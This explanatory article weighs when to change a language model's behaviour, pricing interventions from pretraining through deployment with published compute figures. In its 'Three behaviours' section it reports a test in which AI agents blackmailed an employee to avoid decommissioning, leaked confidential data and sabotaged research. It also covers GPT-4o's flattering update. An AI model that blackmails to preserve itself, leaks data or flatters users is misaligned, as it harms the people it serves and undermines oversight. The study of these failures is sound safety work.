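# Choosing when to change a language model's behaviour: the cost and effect of intervening in pretraining, midtraining, fine-tuning or deployment

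## The four points at which behaviour can be changed

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible fragment is to come next. A developer who wants to change its behaviour, for instance to stop it flattering users, can intervene at four points. The first is pretraining, the longest stage, which trains the model on trillions of words of general text. The next two are midtraining, a shorter stage, and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. Both use much smaller collections of chosen material. The last is deployment, when the model itself no longer changes but developers can surround it with instructions and filters. The choice matters because the largest stage can use more than a hundred times as much text as the smallest, and because later training can weaken a change made earlier.

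### How a model is made

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

The model's weights, or parameters, determine what it does with those tokens. They are billions of numbers by which the model multiplies its input to make a prediction, and they start out random. In training, the model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training program compares its predictions with the actual tokens. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would have made the right token more likely, and adjusts the weight in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Developers raise it quickly at the start of a run and lower it slowly afterwards. They also periodically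 save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, from which they can resume training or train the model differently.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data and checkpoints of every stage. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Predicting the next token is the only task at this stage, so the text is most of what a developer can change. A developer can remove documents, rewrite them, repeat the good ones, or add new ones, including synthetic documents that another model has written in the style of web pages or books. To improve capability, Ettinger and colleagues drew their mix from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and repeated the better text more often.

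Midtraining keeps the next-token task but changes the mix of training data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, which combined the best of the pretraining data with maths and code problems, general-knowledge questions, instructions and written-out reasoning. Training on a further 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model), many of them from long documents, then increased the length of text the model can handle to about 65,000 tokens. The result is the base model. A developer can change which specialised material to use, how much general text to mix with it, and when to introduce it.

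"Midtraining" has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They use it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that keeps some general text in the mix. They reserve "continued pretraining" for a complete switch to specialised text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use "continued pretraining" for training on a final billion tokens of documents after midtraining, half of them repeated from the midtraining data. For comparing stages, it is more useful to define midtraining broadly, as any further next-token training on documents once the base model is complete.

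A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Olmo 3's post-training uses three methods to change that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers to the same request, and training adjusts its weights to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that scored well. The developer controls the conversations, the pairs, the tasks and the scoring. Often only a small part of this material concerns behaviour. For example, 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations that Tice and colleagues used for fine-tuning concerned safety.

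The model's weights stay fixed at deployment, but the developer can still change its behaviour by writing a system prompt (instructions that precede every conversation), adding a filter that checks the output, or changing how the program picks tokens from the model's predictions. None of these methods uses training tokens. When Tice and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, their post-trained models made fewer harmful choices.

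The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for the smaller Olmo 3 model and SmolLM3, another open model. The table lists these counts alongside those from Tice and colleagues, with each stage's share of the total.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion (97%) | 150 billion (2.4%) | 45 billion (0.7%) |
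| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion (71%) | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 37.5 billion (0.3%) |
| Tice and colleagues' 6.9B model | 500 billion (90%) | 50 billion (9%) | about 4 billion (0.7%) |

Post-training is under one per cent in all three. Midtraining ranges from 2.4 to 28 per cent, but part of that spread comes from differences in what is counted as midtraining, since the SmolLM3 figure combines two later stages of base training with the long-context stage.

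### The compute rule

A simple rule turns these token counts into computation. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, training takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications. The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, contains a short derivation. To make a prediction, the computer uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2N operations. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much, 4N, because the computer needs them both for the weights and for the intermediate values that pass between the model's layers. The sum is 6N per token. Developers still use the rule in this form; *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, compares models by it.

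Pretraining Olmo 3 7B took roughly 6 × 7 billion × 5.93 trillion operations, or 2.5 × 10²³. The number of parameters is the same at every stage, so the percentages in the table are also rough shares of training compute.

These estimates are rougher for long passages and for reinforcement learning. The rule leaves out the work of comparing a passage's tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this work because they trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, and it stays small while the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) is well above a twelfth of the passage length. At 65,000 tokens, a twelfth is more than 5,400, and the rule undercounts. The rule also undercounts reinforcement learning, because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them, which takes about 2N operations for each token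 written.

### What has to run again

A synthetic document is only text, so developers can use it at several points. For example, a developer can scatter thousands of stories about an AI system accepting its own shutdown through pretraining, concentrate them in midtraining, or add them in a short final run on the base model. The developer can also rewrite the stories as conversations for fine-tuning, or summarise their message in a paragraph of the system prompt.

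Every stage after the insertion point then has to run again, because each stage starts from the previous one's weights. Tice and colleagues tried three of these placements with documents about well-behaved AI systems. To include the documents from the start, they had to train on about 555 billion tokens and then post-train on 4 billion more. To include them in midtraining only, they could start from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining and train on about 50 billion tokens before the same post-training, a tenth of the work. Including them only in the final billion tokens before post-training brought the total to 5 billion, less than one per cent of the first figure and not much more than fine-tuning alone. Late documents can also have more effect than their number suggests. Among the base models, insertion near the end produced the largest changes.

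The saving depends on having the right checkpoint, which the original developer has but an outsider often lacks. Repeating post-training can also take more compute than its token count implies. Ettinger and colleagues ran their post-training stages several times, with different learning rates and other settings, because they had no theory for predicting which settings suit a given base model.

### Three behaviours

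Which stage is worth paying for depends on what the developer wants to change. The answer differs across three cases.

Developers can use fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, or flattery. A sycophantic chat model might praise a weak business plan, or give up a correct answer because the user objected. This happens in ordinary conversation, and most fine-tuning examples are conversations, so a developer can demonstrate the better behaviour directly.

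The email agent is a harder case. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account, as well as answering questions. In June 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of agentic misalignment, their term for harmful action by an agent against the people it works for. They put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers into invented companies. According to a commentary in Lawfare, they told each model that a company had bought it to work as an autonomous email agent. They gave it a benign goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and access to the company's email archive.

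In the best-known scenario, the emails show that the company is about to decommission the model and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes typical reasoning from models that did so. In it, the model writes that the threat could count as blackmail, calls it an ethical grey area, and goes ahead on the ground that decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests. Other scenarios give the model an incentive to commit corporate espionage by leaking the company's confidential data. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate among Claude models, at 96 per cent, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

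All 16 models misbehaved in some form. *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that either a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement could be enough to trigger the behaviour. It also notes that the models made the harmful choices when ethical options were unavailable. The test therefore shows what a model will do when it has no ethical option, and the 96 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often an email agent in ordinary use would blackmail anyone.

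The case is useful for choosing a stage because its cause seems to lie in two of them. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct and concluded that it mostly had not. The safety data for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. On their account, when the model acted as an agent in a situation those data did not cover, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. As evidence, they report that in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, a developer could either change what the model learns about AI characters in pretraining or fill the gap in the post-training data.

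Dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Fine-tuning can teach the model to refuse questions about it, but the knowledge may remain in the weights, where someone could recover it with a cleverly worded prompt or by fine-tuning the refusal away. Removing the relevant text before pretraining aims to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict filtering left models with very little knowledge of the chosen topics.

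### Five questions to ask of each stage

For any of these behaviours, a developer needs to know whether a change at a given stage works, generalises and persists, what it costs, and how soon they will know the result.

Testing whether a change works requires a comparison, ideally between two models that differ in nothing else. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of one model that differed mainly in their text about AI systems, then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful. The comparison is well controlled, but the test is crude because choosing a harmful option is very different from carrying it out with tools over many steps. The email test is closer to real work, but a model's training data may include descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had both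 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test.

A change generalises if it holds in situations unlike the training examples. Tice and colleagues checked this by writing synthetic documents for 2,671 of their scenarios and none for the other 1,503. A model can score well on a test that resembles its training and still fail to generalise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

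Persistence is how much of a change's effect remains after later training. Researchers can measure it by putting the changed and unchanged models through identical later stages and comparing them at the end. Tice and colleagues did this with fine-tuning and preference training, and Kutasov and colleagues did it with reinforcement learning. No training follows a system prompt, but the prompt works only while someone keeps supplying it.

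Changing a model's behaviour costs money for data preparation and computing, and it can also reduce the model's general ability. Tice and colleagues report that models trained on text about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven standard benchmarks. They could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs with different random starts, so they do not know how much of the drop is due to chance.

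The last question is how soon the result is known, which affects how many attempts a developer gets. A developer can see the effect of a new system prompt within minutes. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their data experiments with supervised fine-tuning because it let them try many versions of a dataset quickly. A change at the start of pretraining shows its full effect only when every later stage has finished, and measurements taken earlier can mislead. One of Tice and colleagues' base models had read extra documents about misbehaving AI, and it chose the harmful action in 51 per cent of the scenarios for which such documents existed, against 45 per cent for the ordinary model. After both models had the same post-training, it chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model.

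## Working out the cost in data, compute and time

Training is only part of what a change costs. The developer also has to write and check new text, repeat every later stage, test the result, and perhaps do all of this several times before the change works. The changed model may be less able than before, each answer may cost more to produce, and the release may slip. The whole bill is

cost = G + n × (T + R + E) + L + c × Q + W

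where

- G is the cost of generating and checking the data,
- n is the number of attempts,
- T is the extra training at the stage where the change enters,
- R is the cost of repeating the stages after it,
- E is the cost of evaluating the result,
- L is the capability cost,
- c is the added running cost of one query (a single request to the finished model) and Q is the number of queries,
- W is the cost of the delay.

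The terms have different units. Developers usually count T and R in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip they train models on. Lost capability lowers benchmark scores, and the cost of a delay depends on the business. The formula is still useful for seeing which term is largest for each option. For a system prompt, the total is almost entirely c × Q. For going back to change the pretraining text, it is mostly T, and for adding documents just before fine-tuning, it is mostly R.

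### One published run, priced

Tice and colleagues published figures for several of the terms. Each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train on 550 billion tokens, using 256 Nvidia GH200s, which use the same processor as the better-known H100. At their assumed price of $1.75 per GPU-hour, each model cost about $35,000.

That averages 36 GPU-hours, or $64, per billion tokens. At that rate, repeating the 50 billion tokens of midtraining takes about 1,800 GPU-hours, while training on a final billion tokens of documents takes 36. Either way, the developer must also repeat the supervised fine-tuning, which takes another 145 GPU-hours for its 4 billion tokens.

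The documents were cheap to generate. The team paid about $500 for roughly a billion synthetic tokens from OpenAI and Google models. The table applies that price to the 5.5 billion tokens they used when inserting documents from the start and the 500 million they used for each later placement.

| Where the documents enter | Base-model training | Repeated fine-tuning | Documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
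| From the start | 20,000 GPU-hours ($35,000) | included | $2,750 | about $38,000 |
| Midtraining only | 1,800 GPU-hours ($3,180) | 145 GPU-hours ($255) | $250 | about $3,700 |
| Final billion tokens | 36 GPU-hours ($64) | 145 GPU-hours ($255) | $250 | about $570 |

In the option that needs the least compute, repeating the fine-tuning takes four times as much compute as training on the new documents, so halving the number of documents would save 18 of the 181 GPU-hours of training.

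Preference training added 30 GPU-hours, or five hours on six B200s, a newer chip. The team made it nine times faster by cutting examples off at 2,048 tokens instead of the 8,192 that Olmo 3 had allowed. With Olmo 3's limit, it would have taken about 270 GPU-hours, more than all the other training for the option that uses the least compute.

These figures assume that every token takes the same amount of compute, but tokens in longer passages take more, and passages grew from 2,048 tokens in pretraining to 16,384 in midtraining. For a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, which is usual at this size, the longer passages could take up to a third more compute, which would raise the 1,800 GPU-hours towards 2,400. The 20,000 GPU-hours also include the original post-training, though this changes the GPU-hours per token by less than one per cent. The figures leave out salaries, failed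 runs and the search for good settings.

Token counts can also be a poor guide to compute when a stage uses its chips inefficiently. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 6,300 GPU-hours. In some versions they replaced the final tenth of the run with a midtraining stage on specially prepared documents. That stage took 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 630 for the part it replaced. The team had put one document in each 2,048-token window and filled the rest with padding, so the chips spent much of their time processing padding. Packing several documents into each window would remove most of the excess.

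Scaling from one training run to another by compute gives the right order of magnitude, but the estimate can easily be wrong by half. By the compute rule, Tice and colleagues' base model took 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion operations, or 2.3 × 10²². Scaling their GPU-hours in proportion predicts 7,900 GPU-hours for Minder and colleagues' model, a quarter more than it took. For SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, the same method predicts a cost of about $170,000. The actual cost was around $250,000, according to *SmolLM2* (2025).

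Evaluation can take very little compute. Tice and colleagues put their scenarios to each model in eight formats, about 33,000 prompts in all. At roughly 250 tokens per prompt, reading them takes a few GPU-minutes. But small models can only handle simple tests. Tice and colleagues write that more realistic tests would need long reasoning and tool use, which their 6.9-billion-parameter models could not manage, and that they chose to train several weak models over fewer capable ones. To test whether a change stops an email agent from blackmailing people, a developer has to pay for a model that can work as an email agent.

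The loss of capability is harder to estimate. Tice and colleagues' models lost 4 benchmark points with insertion from the start and 2 with either later placement. The largest losses from early insertion were on easy science questions, from 85 to 74 per cent, and on everyday physical reasoning, from 66 to 55. Minder and colleagues saw the opposite pattern at the larger of their two scales, where the midtraining versions lost a little ability, though they suggest that this could be random variation. Each team trained only one model per condition, so there is no good reason yet to think that either early or later insertion is safer for capability.

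### What reinforcement learning does to the price

Tice and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, which most developers of reasoning models now use. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), which describes a way of training such models to reason more briefly, gives typical durations for reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model took around ten days on 32 H800s, a variant of the H100. That is about 7,700 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as the supervised fine-tuning in the table took.

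If Tice and colleagues had added a stage of that size, inserting documents from the start would have taken 27,700 GPU-hours instead of 20,000, and inserting them in the final billion tokens would have taken 7,900 instead of 181. The early option would then have taken 3.5 times as many GPU-hours as the late one, rather than 110 times as many. R would have made up almost all of the late option's total.

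In this example reinforcement learning takes 28 per cent of the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar figure by fitting a formula for the best split of a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Developers can depart from the best share without losing much, but the range of good shares rises as compute grows. These models are tiny, so the trend may not continue in larger ones. Minder and colleagues cite reports that laboratories already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

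If that is right, making a change late but before reinforcement learning saves a limited amount of compute, because the reinforcement learning must still be repeated. When reinforcement learning takes half of all training compute, a change in midtraining takes 55 per cent of the compute of a complete new run, and a change in the last documents before post-training takes 50 per cent. A short round of fine-tuning after the reinforcement learning avoids repeating it, which gives developers a strong reason to try fine-tuning first, whatever they think about its effect.

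The largest developers seldom publish the size of their runs, so any figure for them involves guesswork. A round number is 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI models applies and about 4,400 times the size of Tice and colleagues' run. At the same efficiency and price, base-model training would take 88 million GPU-hours and cost $154 million. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so in practice the run would take fewer hours. Repeating midtraining would cost $14 million if it kept its share, and repeating the supervised fine-tuning would cost about $1 million. Reinforcement learning at 28 per cent of the total would cost $60 million, and a developer would have to pay that again after any change to the base model.

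All these costs are for going back to an earlier stage. A developer who is about to train a new base model pays far less, because every later stage has to run anyway. R falls to zero and T shrinks to the added tokens. In Tice and colleagues' case, the 5.5 billion synthetic tokens lengthen the run by one per cent, or 200 GPU-hours. The training costs $350 and the documents cost $2,750. The total of $3,100 is less than the $3,700 for redoing midtraining on a finished model.

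### Writing and checking the documents

Generation can cost much more than $500 per billion tokens. Minder and colleagues wanted to expose their model to a consistent set of values throughout pretraining. They gave another model the opening of each of 51.4 million documents and had it write a first-person reflection, guided by a list of principles they call a constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens each, or 2.7 billion in total.

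Generating 2.7 billion tokens with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took 13,012 GPU-hours, far more than a naive estimate based on the number of operations would suggest. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. At two operations per parameter, generating the tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which chips running at the speed of Tice and colleagues' training would complete in about ten GPU-hours.

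Most of the gap comes from factors the estimate leaves out. Every request contained a long prompt and up to 1,920 tokens of document, so the generator processed far more tokens than it generated. It also produced text that the main training runs did not use, such as a third-person version. The chips reached only 5 to 15 per cent of their arithmetic capacity, because a model generates one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory for each.

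Counting requests gives a better estimate of GPU time than counting tokens. Each GPU produced slightly more than one reflection per second, and at exactly one per second, 51.4 million reflections would take 14,300 GPU-hours. A pilot on 10 million documents gave an even closer forecast. It took 2,631 GPU-hours, which scales up to 13,500 for the full run.

Writing the reflections took twice as much compute as training the model on them. Writing and full pretraining together took 19,300 GPU-hours, while writing and the midtraining stage alone took 14,900, before fine-tuning. Waiting until midtraining saved less than a quarter of the total because writing (G) accounted for most of the compute.

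Reflections take up a smaller share of the compute for a large model, because writing one takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model trained on it. Suppose a developer annotated a tenth of the documents in a 15-trillion-token corpus, thirty times the size of Minder and colleagues'. At the same rate, writing the reflections would take 390,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of the 88 million GPU-hours for the hypothetical large run.

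Fine-tuning data takes little compute to generate because the developer needs less of it. Minder and colleagues used 160 GPU-hours to write about 480,000 assistant responses with the same generator. Each response took slightly more compute than a reflection, but there were a hundred times fewer responses.

Reading all 51.4 million reflections at one minute each would take one person more than 400 working years, so the team used human reviews to develop a judge model. Six people wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections, scoring each reflection for relevance, specificity, tone and use of the constitution. The team then revised the instructions of the judge, Kimi K2.5, about fifty times, until its decisions to accept or reject matched the reviewers' in about 80 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.37 to 0.55, indicating only moderate agreement.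 Once the judge's instructions were final, another model used its scores to improve the generator's prompt.

The team also used the judge to help choose the generator. They first screened about ten models for speed. Estimates for the 102 million documents originally planned ran from 10,800 GPU-hours with gpt-oss-120b to 1.7 million with Kimi K2.5. They then compared four models on the same 5,000 documents. The judge accepted 95.4 per cent of the reflections from Qwen and 90.6 per cent of those from gpt-oss-120b, which would have needed about half as much compute. The gap was a little wider on harmful documents, which mattered most for teaching values. Better software settings cut the estimate for one of the four candidates from 89,900 GPU-hours to 32,000 without changing the length of its output.

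In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a much smaller model could do the writing for ordinary pretraining text. They had models of different sizes rewrite web pages as tables, maths problems, tutorials or question-and-answer lists. For each rewriting model, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks.

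Increasing the generator's size beyond about a billion parameters brought almost no benefit. With the maths prompt, text from Google's Gemma 3 gave a score of 13.80 when the 270-million-parameter version wrote it, 15.31 with the 1-billion version and 14.76 with the 27-billion version. When a larger model, with 6.2 billion parameters, learned from the text, moving from the smallest generator to the 1-billion one added 2.46 points, and moving from there to a 12-billion one added only 0.21. Changing the random start moved scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the gain from 270 million to 1 billion is clearly larger than the noise, but most of the differences above that size are close to it. Generators of 12 or 27 billion parameters took five to ten times as much GPU time.

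The exception was a prompt to reason about a page and plan before rewriting it. With that prompt, a 4-billion-parameter generator did better than a 1-billion-parameter one, by 14.58 to 13.72.

Niklaus and colleagues used these findings to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens written by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. It took about 14,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 352,000 by their figures for REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter model. FinePhrase also needed only slightly more compute than Minder and colleagues' reflections, although it has 180 times as many tokens.

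Niklaus and colleagues measured knowledge, reading and reasoning but not behaviour, so their results don't show that a developer could use a tiny model to write documents about well-behaved AI systems. Judging whether a passage raises a problem of consent or deception is harder than rewriting a page as a table, which preserves what the page already contains. The task is closer to the prompt that did benefit from a larger model. Minder and colleagues rejected two models that were within their budget, one of them with 9 billion parameters, after finding quality problems in early checks.

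However, they compared the generators by the judge's scores and did not train a model on each one's output. Niklaus and colleagues show that text that scores better can be worse for training. In a sample of 1,000 maths problems, Qwen 3 followed the requested format every time, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. The model trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. The researchers attribute this to variety, since 115 of the Qwen outputs opened with identical words, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A developer choosing a generator for behavioural documents would do well to train a small model on a sample from each candidate, which at this scale costs less than generating the full set with the wrong one.

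### Paying once or paying on every query

A developer can often train a behaviour into the model or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Training uses compute once, whereas the filter uses it on every query, so the filter uses less compute in total until the number of queries passes some threshold.

The compute rule gives that number. Let the model have N parameters, and let the change require training on D tokens, including any repeated stages. This costs 6ND operations. Let the filter be a second model, with F parameters, that reads the query and the answer, m tokens in all. Reading takes two operations per parameter per token, so each check costs 2Fm. The two bills are equal when

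Q = 6ND ÷ 2Fm = 3 × (N ÷ F) × (D ÷ m)

The option from Tice and colleagues that needs the least compute has a D of 5 billion tokens. If the filter is one-tenth the size of the model and each exchange is 1,000 tokens, this option breaks even at 150 million queries. Midtraining breaks even at 1.6 billion queries and complete retraining at 17 billion. A service that answers 10 million queries a day would reach these points after 15 days, five months and four and a half years. If the filter were as large as the model, the service would reach each point in a tenth of the time.

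If the filter grows in proportion to the model, the comparison between retraining and filtering depends on the number of training tokens per token checked, not on the model's size. Reinforcement learning adds to the training tokens. In the hypothetical large run, repeating the reinforcement learning takes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A filter with 10 billion parameters could check 2 trillion exchanges with the same compute. At a billion queries a day, that would take more than five years, which is longer than most models stay in service. A filter therefore takes less compute than going back to change the base model of a large reasoning system. If the same change were planned before a new base model was trained, and added one per cent to its training tokens, only the compute for the documents and those extra tokens would need to be compared with the filter's.

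Compute is often the smaller part of a filter's cost. At Tice and colleagues' price and training speed, a filter a tenth the size of their model could check a million exchanges for about $1.50. If it wrongly blocked one harmless answer in a thousand, and each mistake cost the developer one cent in lost business or support, those million exchanges would cost another $10. That would raise c more than sevenfold, so the break-even point would come after about an eighth as many exchanges.

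The calculation also assumes that either method would be enough alone. If a developer intends to keep the filter as a second line of defence, training the model saves none of the filter's cost, so training is worthwhile only for the failures it prevents. A filter can also be kept when the model is replaced, whereas a change to the weights usually has to be made again in the next base model.

### How long it takes, and how many attempts fit in a year

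Tice and colleagues' 20,000 GPU-hours come to 78 hours on 256 chips, a little over three days. Minder and colleagues needed 40 hours on 160 chips. The hypothetical large run would take 73 days on 50,000 chips. Doubling the number of chips would at best halve that time, since more chips mean more failures and more time spent passing results between them.

The next table shows the most attempts that would fit in a year, given such durations. It assumes that runs follow one another without a break and that the later stages run after every change. The middle column adds the ten days of reinforcement learning from *Anti-Length Shift*. The last column assigns 28 per cent of the compute to reinforcement learning and keeps the other stages in the same proportions as in Tice and colleagues' runs.

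| Where the change enters | 6.9B model, no reinforcement learning | 6.9B model, ten days of reinforcement learning | 10²⁶-operation run on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 110 | 27 | 3 or 4 |
| Midtraining | 600 | 34 | 10 |
| Last documents before post-training | 1,200 | 35 | 13 |

Without reinforcement learning, a late change allows ten times as many attempts as an early one. With it, the advantage falls to about a third at the smaller size, and to between three and four times for the large run. Real numbers would be well below all of these, because a developer has to test each result and decide what to try next, and the same chips are also needed for other work, including answering users.

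The number of attempts matters because few changes work the first time. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, a developer needs three on average. At the scale of the large run, three attempts take about ten months for a change at the start of pretraining and three months for one at the end.

Tice and colleagues tested their models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining and found that the rate of harmful choices usually settled early in the stage. Each interval takes about 300 GPU-hours, compared with 1,800 for the whole of midtraining. A developer could therefore abandon a poor mix of documents early, although the test would not show how much of the effect survives post-training. Trials on smaller models save more compute, to the extent that their results carry over to larger ones.

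*SmolLM2* describes another response to expensive runs. Its developers wanted to compare several schedules for mixing the data by training from scratch with each, but the cost of $250,000 a run put them off. Instead, they trained once, in four phases, and adjusted the mixture based on what they saw along the way. This made adjustment affordable, but they never saw what a different schedule would have produced. Cost will discourage repetition much more strongly when a run costs $154 million.

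Developers do not start new base models often. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released OLMo 2 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025. Release dates don't reliably show how often commercial laboratories start new base models, because the laboratories rarely announce when they begin a pretraining run and a new product name can refer to anything from a new base model to further post-training of an old one.

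The wait between choosing the pretraining text and seeing how the released model behaves is longer than the pretraining run. Anthropic had finished pretraining Claude Haiku 4.5 before it published the email-agent test in June 2025, and released the model in October. If someone had traced a fault to the pretraining text on release day, the choice of that text would have been at least four months old, plus the length of the run.

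By then, repeating pretraining is the least attractive remedy. The developer would have to pay for every stage a second time and either withhold the faulty model or keep selling it for months. Post-training settings that suited the old base model might not suit the new one, and safety tests on the old model would not apply to the new one. If the diagnosis was wrong, the fault could remain even after all this work. Fine-tuning or a filter can reduce the harm within days, and the developer can change the pretraining text when it trains its next base model, for little more than the cost of the documents. Even a developer convinced that pretraining caused the fault will therefore usually patch the current model and leave the change to the pretraining text for the next one.

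Laboratories' choices fit this reasoning. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers explain that they focused on midtraining because it is "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted." Derisking a change means establishing that it will not damage the model before committing a major run to it. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, around 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on documents about misbehaving AI and gave a third neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so testing a very small amount of new text required running the later stages three times.

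In the experiment, the researchers saw little improvement outside tests that resembled the documents, and they add that earlier changes might shape a model more durably. Ease of adoption is therefore a much better guide to which experiments will get done than to which stage works best. Tice and colleagues also recommend late insertion, partly because teams can then avoid retraining the model completely. If laboratories mostly follow that advice, evidence about late changes will accumulate quickly, while evidence about early changes will come mainly from models small enough to pretrain several times.

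## Changes made at deployment

When a released model misbehaves, its developer usually starts with changes that don't alter the weights. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter, change the model's internal calculations as it generates text, restrict who may use the model and for what, or go back to an earlier version. In April 2025, an update made the model behind ChatGPT much more sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt and began restoring the old version within four days of releasing the update, but reducing the sycophancy through training took until August.

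### Prompts, rollback and the GPT-4o episode

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. It came from a new round of post-training that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

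Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Willison (2025), a software developer, posted both versions of the prompt on his blog. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" with a short passage, including an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the fault and that the new wording was a stopgap during the rollback.

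A system prompt works because the model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so a sentence at the start of a conversation affects every later prediction. The size of the effect depends on earlier training. For example, OpenAI trains its models to follow the system prompt over outside developers' instructions, and developers' instructions over users' instructions, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

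The replacement passage adds little compute per query. It has 26 words, or about 36 tokens, which would add 3.6 per cent to the compute for an exchange of 1,000 tokens. The developer can avoid most of this by storing and reusing the intermediate results for the prompt, which are the same in every conversation. Without this reuse, prompts of several thousand words would require a lot of extra compute.

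Going back to an earlier version needs no training and no extra compute per query, only a saved copy of the old weights. But the developer loses everything else in the update. OpenAI had also meant this update to make better use of memory and fresher data. The old version's faults also return.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the rollback was complete, listed changes to core training techniques among the steps still planned. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, fourteen weeks after the rollback began. During training, OpenAI scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among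 paying users.

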